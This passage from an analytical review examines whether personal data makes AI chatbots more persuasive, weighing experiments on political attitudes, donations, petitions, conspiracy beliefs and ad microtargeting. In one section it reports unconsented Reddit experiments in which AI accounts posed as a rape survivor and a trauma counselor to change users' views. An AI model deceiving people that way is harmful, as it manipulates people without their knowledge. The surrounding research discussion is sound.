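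In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one of three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion. The others are that every claim adds a little, and that a long list of arguments makes a case look strong. They can't distinguish the three with their data. If the first is right, the small gain from personal data is specific to long text conversations, and a user model would help more where there is room for only one argument, as in an advertisement or an email subject line.

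### The chatbot without a profile could still listen

The comparison group's chatbot had no profile, but it could talk about rebates as soon as Dana complained about her heating bill. It would then be using a user model built from what she had just said. The written reasons were probably the most useful part of the profile, and people tend to give such reasons when asked for their opinion. The comparison chatbot could therefore learn almost at once much of what the personalized chatbot had in advance.

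So the 0.43 points are not the gain over the best uniform message. If adapting during a conversation helps, the full gain from personalization is larger than 0.43 points, but this comparison can't be used to measure how much larger.

The experiments give a rough idea of how much a chatbot might gain by adapting to what people say. Some participants read a 200-word message by an AI instead of talking to one. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more than the messages did. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. If the whole advantage of conversation came from adapting, then adapting would be worth seven or eight times as much as the profile. That estimate is surely too high, since conversations also contain more facts and hold people's attention for longer. The poor results of deep canvassing suggest that the advantage does not come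 from asking people about themselves, although a chatbot can also adapt to what people volunteer.

### Tests with a single message

An experiment with single messages avoids this problem because the AI has no replies to learn from. The 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts used single messages and found no gain from tailoring. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4, an old model, and its profiles contained no reasons in the participants' own words. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz also disputed its conclusions in a published reply.

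Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared single messages and conversations directly. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one with 1,819 people on whether teachers' personal views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

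- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the participant had said at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, which roughly matches how closely each approach fits the individual. All four approaches worked, moving opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

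Argyle and colleagues designed their American experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. A benefit of that size would have made tailored messages at least 50% more persuasive than the generic one, and the experiments would probably have detected it, but they had almost no chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43 points. Judging by how much opinions varied in the UK studies, an experiment would need more than 40,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. The American results are therefore evidence against a large benefit from tailoring, but they cannot show whether a small one exists.

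The American experiments' results on conversation also differ from those of the UK studies. Both experiments should have detected a 3-point advantage for conversation, so small samples probably don't explain its absence. GPT-4 may have argued less informatively in its six turns than the later models did, or opinions on the two issues may have been harder to change. Either way, giving an AI the chance to adapt doesn't guarantee that it will be more persuasive.

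### What the expert persuaders show about reading people

Human experts provide another check, since understanding the person they are talking to is supposed to be part of their skill. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. In typed conversations with strangers, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, compared with 7.2 points for ordinary survey-takers who had done well in a persuasion tournament.

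Listening didn't seem to help the human persuaders much either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. No human persuader stood out as exceptionally good. The highest individual effect the researchers estimated was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

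If tailoring an argument to a stranger made it much more persuasive, at least a few of these 275 people would probably have found a way to do it. This favors the explanation that there is little to gain, at least in short text conversations between strangers. However, the persuaders couldn't see or hear the people they were talking to and had no history with them. The researchers note that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

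The AI's advantage had little to do with knowing its audience. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters who had trained against it, and it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only by about half as much.

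The limit on length and speed changed several things at once, so its effect doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89), and after adjusting for it the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

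### Donations and petitions

All of the results so far concern what people say they think. In the last of the expert experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

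These effects mostly faded. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. On political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs, and counted how many signed with their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first study also gave 4.9 percentage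 points more of a bonus to the organization behind the petition.

The strategies that worked best on attitudes were not the ones that worked best on behavior. In the second study, using facts about the issue to argue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, at 16.2 points. An instruction that described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them during the conversation worked best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. This is only weak evidence for adapting to the individual, because the runner-up reached 21.2 points and, with about 1,000 people per strategy, the gap could easily be due to chance.

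Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (r = 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). With so few conditions, those figures are also compatible with correlations of up to about 0.5 in the first study and 0.8 in the second. The reversal for factual arguments is more convincing, because it appeared when the researchers compared the same strategies on both outcomes and it fits what participants reported. They reported learning more in the conditions that changed attitudes most, but not in the ones that produced the most signatures.

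Conversations changed attitudes mostly among participants who didn't yet support the petition, but produced signatures mostly among those who already did. To get signatures, a persuader might therefore need to know what stops a sympathetic person from acting, such as a lack of time or a dislike of mailing lists, which a profile of political opinions wouldn't show.

The researchers list personalized versus generic messages among the comparisons that could give different results for behavior than for attitudes, and they urge others to measure this one. Their own experiments varied the model, the petition and the strategy, but not whether the AI had personal data. The 0.43-point gain was measured in attitudes, so it cannot be used to estimate how many more signatures or donations a profile would bring.

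## Studies in which personal data did help

In several smaller experiments, personal data seems to have made AI far more persuasive than it did in the UK studies. If these results are right, a better profile or a different setting can produce the large gain that the UK researchers didn't find. But many of these experiments did not compare the personalized AI with the same AI without the data.

### Short debates against GPT-4

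The most quoted result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 American adults debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, learned which side they had to argue, and then debated an opponent in writing for ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

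The main results compare each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half of the people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, an 81.2% increase in the odds would mean that about 64% of those who debated the personalized GPT-4 did.

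The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 the data. The data alone raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The paper originally gave P = 0.04 for this comparison and claimed that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced the original P value to a calculation error and withdrew the claim. They now say this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives an advantage.

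A 48.7% increase would still be a large gain if it were real. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 moved people 0.14 points toward its side on the five-point scale when it had personal data, and slightly away when it didn't. The data therefore added more than 0.14 points, equivalent to 3.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, or about eight times the UK figure.

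But the experiment, with 150 debates for each kind of opponent, was too small to measure such a gain. Judging by how much individual shifts varied, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more on a 0 to 100 scale, which is larger than the effect of a whole conversation in the UK studies. If the true gain were 0.43 points, an estimate of 3.5 or more would not be surprising.

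A real gain is plausible in these debates because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per round, which left room for very few arguments. The UK chatbots had room for many, so predicting which one would work mattered less. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between GPT-4's texts with and without the data, and they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. A user model should help with choosing issues, but they didn't test this explanation.

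Other papers have attributed the whole 81.2% to personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* calls it "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization", which confuses odds with probability and omits that the comparison was with human debaters. The paper used that figure to set its sample size. In its own experiment, GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* cites the debates as evidence that people rate personalized content as more persuasive than generic content, but the debaters rated only their agreement with the proposition.

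The debates have been influential partly because there was little else to cite. They were the only experiment with personalized persuasion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*.

### "When", not "if"

Some older positive results used psychological profiles. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were more influential than non-personalized ones. Later that year, Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from demographic profiles, and Teeny and Matz replied that researchers should ask *when* rather than *if* generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion.

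Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered two objections. They agreed with the first, that GPT-4 had not personalized its messages enough, because they had found only marginal (though statistically significant) signs of personalization in the texts. This is a serious limitation, because even a perfect profile can add little when the messages are nearly the same. But the messages can't have been interchangeable on every issue, because the wrongly tailored ones about NATO did much worse than the others.

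The second objection was that a null result was to be expected because the profiles contained simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts called this puzzling, because decades of political science show that party, age, race and gender shape people's attitudes, and because campaigns can obtain those facts, unlike personality scores. Campaigns' access to demographics is a good reason to test them. The point about attitudes is weaker, because a fact that predicts what someone thinks of a carbon tax may not predict which argument would change their mind.

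The two sides disagree less than it seems from their exchange. Hackenburg and Margetts had expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalization, and concluded only that current models don't guarantee one. They also noted that, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited, theirs measured attitude change directly in a large randomized experiment. The later UK experiments didn't test personality profiles either, so that part of Teeny and Matz's objection still applies.

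Simulated audiences are a poor test of whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which simulated users behaved in a much more environmentally friendly way in response to personalized chatbots. When the chatbots were tried on real people, personalization made no significant difference to their behavior.

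### Donation appeals written for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured donations. Participants saw six short posts from cancer charities on one page and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, and others addressed readers of a particular age group, gender, political leaning and level of religiosity. The first study had 658 participants and the second had 642.

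Each participant also saw posts written for someone with the opposite characteristics. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see appeals written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. These swapped posts help to explain why tailoring works when it does. Writing for a particular audience might make a post more vivid or specific, and so more persuasive to anyone. Swapped posts have the same advantage, so if correctly tailored posts persuade people more, the likely reason is that they fit the reader.

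That comparison overstates the gain from personalization, as it did with the NATO messages. In the carbon tax example, giving Dana and Omar each the right message is 4 points better than giving each the wrong one, but only 1.5 points better than giving both the best uniform message. For a charity deciding whether to collect data, the relevant comparison is with the generic posts.

In the first study, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, but they raised more than the swapped posts, by 3.8 percentage points of the money donated. In the second study, the average correctly tailored post received 13.7% of a participant's bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a swapped one. Correct data therefore increased donations by almost a quarter, and wrong data barely changed them. In both studies, however, people gave GPT-4.5's swapped posts fewer likes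 than generic ones and rated them less persuasive.

In the second study, all six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored post could do well by taking money from the generic post beside it. If a charity sent each person only one appeal, tailoring it might raise total income by less than the study found, or not at all.

The difference between the two studies may also be partly due to chance. The researchers think tailoring worked better in the second study because the human writers were addressing their own demographic group. That could explain an improvement only in the human-written posts, since GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies. But the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. Readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94.

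The swapped posts are still evidence against the strongest version of the view that there is little to gain from personal data, since the same text can appeal to some kinds of people more than others. But a writer who knows nothing about the reader can avoid most of the mismatch between text and reader by leaving out the cues that put some readers off.

### Profiles inferred from Reddit posts

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on people who didn't know they were in a study. For several months from late 2024, they ran AI accounts that replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. For some posts, a second model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the AI tailored its comment to that profile.

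The users had not consented, and some of the AI accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after widespread condemnation the researchers decided not to publish it.

In an early draft of the results, personalized AI comments had a success rate of about 18% and generic AI comments about 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The draft is weak evidence because the study was never published. At face value, the AI was very persuasive but gained almost nothing from the inferred profile. However, people on the forum explain their reasoning when they post, so even the generic comments could address the poster's reasons without any other information about them.

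### Heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* used physiological data, which questionnaires don't collect. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of each person's conversations, the chatbot received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn. People moved toward the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%).

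On average, the data was associated with an extra 0.57 points of movement on a seven-point scale. That equals nearly 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than 20 times the gain in the UK studies. But the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and with so few participants, a handful of unusually persuadable people could change the result a lot. Each person also discussed a different topic in each conversation, so some of the extra movement may come from the topics.

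The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that the study didn't test the data separately from the instructions for using it. Whenever the researchers gave the chatbot the data, they also told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. Those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. With the data and instructions, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. In the UK studies, asking people about their views before arguing was less persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. A chatbot that asks less and asserts more might therefore persuade people better regardless of their heart data.

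The researchers did separate the data from the instructions in a small preliminary test, but only to see how the replies changed. Judges saw signs that the chatbot adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the data. The chatbot evidently used the measurements, but the test does not show that it read anyone's emotions correctly or that the changes made its replies more persuasive. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate.

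Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Before that, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the data. Afterwards, the advantage fell to 0.33 points. People may resist this kind of personalization when they know about it, but the later conversations might have differed anyway, and the attitude results showed no clear change.

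### Arguments aimed at a person's reasons

A persuader who knows Dana's age, party and heart rate still has to guess why she opposes the carbon tax. In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), language models asked participants about an opinion they held strongly and the belief central to it, called the "focal belief". Dana's might be that the tax would make her heating unaffordable. Participants then received, at random, a factual argument against their focal belief, a factual argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned (a "distal belief"), or a placebo.

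Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects lasted at least a week. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed people's overall opinions more, and the change lasted longer. This may explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without changing the related opinion. If Dana learns that the tax would be easy to administer, she may accept the point and still oppose the tax because of her heating bill.

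This study is some of the best evidence that the right fact about a person can make an argument more persuasive. A language model wrote factual arguments for both groups about an issue they cared about, and the groups differed in whose reasons the arguments addressed. The result suggests that the same person can respond quite differently to different arguments, which must be true for a user model to be useful.

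However, there are better uniform messages than an argument against a distal belief, which might be a weak choice for nearly everyone because it addresses something people don't mention. If most opponents of a carbon tax worry about cost, a campaign could address their focal belief with a single leaflet and no personal data. The gain from personalization depends on how much people's reasons vary, which a comparison of focal with distal beliefs doesn't measure.

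### Rebutting one person's evidence for a conspiracy theory

People's reasons for believing conspiracy theories probably vary a lot. In experiments from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and then had GPT-4 argue against the theory. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports an average reduction in belief of about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

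In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to test which parts of the treatment mattered. Participants typically rated their belief at about 81 at the start, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

| Model | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
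| GPT-4 | Told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Single tailored message | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Most of the effect disappeared when GPT-4 argued without facts and reasoning and turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. The back-and-forth of conversation mattered much less. After adjusting for the small drop in the control group, a single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

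These experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed, because every version that argued against a theory responded to the participant's own account of it. Some of that tailoring is trivial, because any rebuttal has to address the theory the person believes. The experiments leave open whether rebutting the specific evidence a person cites works better than the best standard rebuttal of the same theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary personalization directly.

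The short conversations had about half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer factual claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). In the UK studies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the short conversations would have been about 2.5 points less persuasive. But belief fell further in them, and the interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasion to 6.9 points more. As Costello and colleagues suggest, having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. If so, knowing which evidence a person relies on should help persuade them.

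### Did the other experiments use the wrong facts?

The experiments on reasons suggest that demographic profiles were a poor test of what a user model can do. If so, other studies found small gains because they used the wrong data.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some experiments gave the AI people's own reasons and still found little benefit. The UK chatbots had participants' written explanations, although the chatbots they were compared with could learn similar things during the conversation. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the AI sent a single message, so it could not learn from replies. Messages tailored to participants' own statements still did not clearly beat the generic one, though the experiments could have missed a small gain.

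How much personal data helps may depend on the subject. On a familiar political issue, a few common reasons probably account for most people's opinions, so a good general argument addresses many people's reasons. A believer in a conspiracy theory may rely on one odd detail, such as a flag that seems to wave on the moon, which a general rebuttal could easily leave out. Knowing a person's reasons would then help much more in debunking conspiracy theories than in campaigning for a carbon tax. Testing this would require comparing tailored and generic rebuttals of the same beliefs.

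Even if reasons turn out to be valuable, they are unusually easy to get. Participants in these experiments gave theirs in a few sentences, minutes before the AI replied. A persuader could learn Dana's reasons by asking her why she opposes the tax, without buying her data or reading years of her messages. So these experiments give some support to the weak-model reading's claim that profiles are too thin, but not to its prediction that the advantage will go to whoever has the longest record of a person's life.

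## Matching tested political messages to voters

In most of the AI experiments, the persuader had to guess which argument would suit a person. A campaign with enough money can instead test its messages on thousands of people, record which message persuaded which kind of person, and use the results to choose messages for everyone else. Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt, Berinsky and Rand did this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They also compared the matched messages with the best single message for everyone, so their study is the clearest measurement so far of what personalization can add to a political campaign.

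### How the matching worked

The researchers simulated two campaigns on Lucid, an online survey platform, in 2022. One supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and the other opposed a universal basic income. MIT News describes the procedure:

1. More than 23,000 people took part in a pretest. A control group received only basic information about the policy, and each of the others watched one of many video ads.
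2. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which ad would work best on a person with given traits.
3. More than 5,000 new people then took part in the comparison. They received either the basic information, the ad that had done best in the pretest, a randomly chosen ad, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on them.

Using new people made the comparison fair. Chance usually explains part of the winning ad's lead in a pretest and part of the patterns a model finds in its training data, and that part doesn't carry over to a new sample. The method also avoided a weakness of the GPT-4 experiments, because it didn't require guessing what a rural Democrat would find convincing.

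On average, the matched ads were about 70% more effective than the best uniform ad, whereas personal data accounted for only about a twentieth of a conversation's effect in the UK experiments. Comparing percentages can exaggerate the difference, because one ad usually changes opinion much less than a nine-minute conversation. A 70% gain would be 2.1 points if the best ad moved opinion by 3 points, about five times the gain from personal data in the UK experiments, but only 0.7 points if the best ad moved opinion by 1 point. Still, a larger gain is plausible for ads, because they have room for only one or two arguments.

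The advantage depended heavily on the issue. According to *Political micro targeting*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the matched immigration ads were more than twice as persuasive as the single best ad. The advantage on universal basic income must therefore have been well below 70%. Two issues are too few to show which result is more typical.

In a further experiment, the researchers used the model to choose each person's issue as well as the ad. The imaginary campaign wanted to move people to the left on several issues, so it might talk to Dana about health care and to Omar about the carbon tax. According to Gilbert + Tobin, matching did slightly worse than showing everyone a single well-tested ad, although it clearly beat a campaign that did no testing. One might have expected matching to help more here, because issues differ from one another more than ads on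 the same issue do.

A likely reason is that some ads are much better than others, so showing everyone the best one is hard to beat. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, found that one campaign message can be many times more effective than another with the same goal, and that none of the theories tested reliably predicted which messages would be strong. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) examined 146 experiments run by campaigns, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and found small but meaningful differences in the ads' effectiveness.

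### Why the gain stopped at one trait

The researchers also varied how many traits the model could use, from one to four. Using one trait, such as party, gave as much advantage as using several.

This is good evidence for some kind of ceiling. If people's responses depended on a mixture of party, age, ideology and moral values, each additional trait should have made the predictions more accurate and increased the gain. The gain stayed flat, which suggests that the first trait had already captured most of what the others could predict. But Coppock's idea of parallel persuasion implies a different ceiling, under which even the first trait would have been useless.

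The other explanation is that the model didn't have enough data to use the extra traits. Suppose 10,000 people test 20 ads, and opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two ads within one group, for increasingly narrow groups:

| Traits used | Groups | People per ad in each group | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 1.6 |
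| Party (three categories) | 3 | 167 | 2.7 |
| Party, age and gender (two categories each for age and gender) | 12 | 42 | 5.5 |

If the ads really differ by 2 or 3 points within a group, a campaign that divides people into 12 groups will choose ads largely by luck. A good model does better than this table implies, because it can use data from one group to improve its predictions for similar groups. But it still takes far more people to show that an ad works on older Democratic women than to show that it works on Democrats.

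Gilbert + Tobin write that the advantage was greatest with a single trait. This would be expected if the extra traits mostly added noise to the predictions, but it could also be chance. Only part of the sample of 5,000 saw matched ads, and the researchers divided that group further by the number of traits used, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The traits also described what kind of person someone was without explaining why they held their opinion.

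A shortage of data limits real campaigns too. Rand told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook learns whether people bought them and can keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns whether an ad changed anyone's vote. So even if finer targeting could work, campaigns might never collect enough data to do it.

Using more traits did seem to help in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of messages encouraging people to buy efficient light bulbs. The researchers scored the energy intensity of people's choices, so lower scores were better. When a model matched messages to people using the ten most informative traits, the average score was 1.86, compared with 1.87 for the best uniform message. With twenty traits, it was 1.84, compared with 1.88. The apparent fourfold increase in the gain, from 0.01 to 0.04, is not very reliable, because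 the scores are a model's estimates and a gain of 0.01 could be mostly rounding. But it is a reason not to assume that using more than one trait never helps.

Climate policy should also be a good topic for fine targeting, because different groups prefer different policies. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes an experiment that used climate messages for this reason. Even so, very fine targeting was not a uniquely powerful way to persuade people.

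### Similar groups can contain different people

Coppock and colleagues' tests of 2016 presidential campaign ads are the best-known evidence that people respond alike. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The average campaign ad moved people's rating of a candidate in the intended direction by the equivalent of 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which chance could explain.

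Responses differed little by party. Democrats' ratings moved 0.9 points more than Republicans' on average, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Ads that attacked a candidate worked about as well as ads that promoted one, and residents of swing states responded much like residents of other states. Coppock and colleagues conclude that an ad's effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person" and that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting.

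That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers compared group averages, which can be identical even when individuals respond differently. Suppose that half of each party resembles Dana and the other half resembles Omar. The cost message then moves both parties by 6 points on average, and the fairness message moves both by 5. Democrats and Republicans appear to move in parallel, and knowing someone's party doesn't help choose a message. But a perfect user model would add 1.5 points by distinguishing the Danas from the Omars.

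Coppock's broader work on parallel persuasion has the same limitation, because it compares groups such as Democrats and Republicans and so can't show that two people in the same party respond alike. It is strong evidence against the popular belief that partisans reject whatever the other side would find convincing. It also gives some reason to doubt large individual differences, since party is related to much else about a person. The 2016 study didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because the researchers had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

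Even the group averages were less uniform than the conclusion suggests. The researchers ran four tests of whether effects were the same everywhere, two across experiments and two across subgroups defined by party and type of state. The test of subgroups' candidate ratings clearly rejected uniformity (P = 0.0002). The other three did not, but their P values were between 0.07 and 0.10. The paper had printed one of these as 0.96, which would have been much better support for uniformity, but the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects it to 0.0961.

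Coppock and colleagues accept that responses to political ads may differ, but they consider the estimated differences small. On the 0 to 100 scale, the effects on candidate ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across experiments and 3.8 across subgroups. These figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 3.3 points among different subgroups' responses to the same ad. If all of that variation came from differences in which ad worked best for which subgroup, a campaign with two ads that were equally effective on average could gain about 1.9 points by showing each subgroup the ad that worked better for that subgroup. That gain is larger than the average effect of showing an ad at all.

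The real gain would be smaller, because some of the variation is useless for choosing a message. Ads for the Democratic side moved Democrats by about 2.7 points, while ads for the Republican side moved them by about −0.7. No campaign can choose between the two sides' ads, so that difference can only help it decide whom to target. For voting intentions, the estimated variation was no larger across subgroups than across experiments. The 2016 data therefore rule out large effects of any kind, but matching could still increase a small effect by a large percentage, as Tappin and colleagues found for immigration.

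This may also explain why Hewitt finds large differences between messages while Coppock finds small ones. When the average effect is close to zero, an ad can have several times that effect and still move people by only a few points.

### Ads chosen to appeal to different people

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, gave personalization a better chance by choosing five Trump campaign ads that differed sharply. They were aimed at different audiences, and none seemed likely to beat all the others. The ads attacked Joe Biden over gun control, his son's alleged corruption, a remark about Black Trump supporters, the treatment of veterans, and his supposed contempt for ordinary people. On 28 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, 1,500 Americans each watched one of the ads, assigned at random. A model trained on their responses then used nine traits to choose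 an ad for each of 900 new people.

Matching had no detectable effect on average or among partisans. But among 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, matching increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with random ads. Random ads are normally too weak a comparison, but that matters less here because the model used all five ads about equally often, and Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of the effect on these voters to better matching rather than to showing the stronger ads more often.

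The 7.1-point effect is implausibly large. With five ads that were equally effective on average and had uncorrelated effects, even a perfect user model could gain 7.1 points only if each ad's effect varied between people with a standard deviation of about 6 points. With the weak user model from the earlier examples (r = 0.34), the standard deviation would have to be about 18 points. Yet the average ad in the 2016 experiments moved voting intentions by less than 1 point. The two significant results were also among nine that Jacobs-Harukawa estimated for different parties and outcomes, and the one for voting was not significant under a different statistical model (P = 0.08).

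Other researchers have found more convincing signs that people respond differently to the same message, but their data can't show how much is gained by choosing a message for each person. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalyzed an experiment with climate ads aimed at Republicans. A model could distinguish people likely to respond well from people the ads were likely to push the other way. A campaign could use this to avoid showing the ads to the second group, but finding out whether another ad would have persuaded them would require comparing several ads on the same kinds of people.

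### Ads matched to personality

Matching messages to demographics doesn't test Cambridge Analytica's claim that it could exploit voters' personalities. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested the idea with one trait, openness to experience, which is how much people seek out the new over the familiar. They used a language model to score how well the wording of ten real political ads from Facebook would appeal to open people. British participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in a personality questionnaire.

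In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the person's openness and the ad's. The researchers then had GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT rewrite ads, once for open people and once for less open people. The effect shrank to 0.01 for GPT-3, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. The models are now old, so these figures matter mostly as an early test of AI-written personality targeting.

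The figures may have dropped because the models rewrote the ads badly, and GPT-3's two versions differed very little. But the original result may also have been partly about politics. People high in openness tend to lean left, so an ad whose wording appeals to them may also express views they already hold. Because rewriting one ad in two ways keeps its message roughly the same, the smaller figures are a better estimate of what matching the style can add.

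Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when messages reach many people. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. However, "persuaded" here means that someone rates an ad above the middle of the persuasiveness scale, which doesn't require a change of opinion. The researchers defend this measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes and intentions at r = 0.41, but people may rate an ad highly because they already agree with it.

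A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), again found higher ratings for matched ads in three studies. A popup warning that an ad seemed tailored to the reader made no meaningful difference. The participants were all in the top or bottom 30% for openness, and the "non-targeted" ads didn't match their personality. Both choices make an effect easier to detect but exaggerate its practical size.

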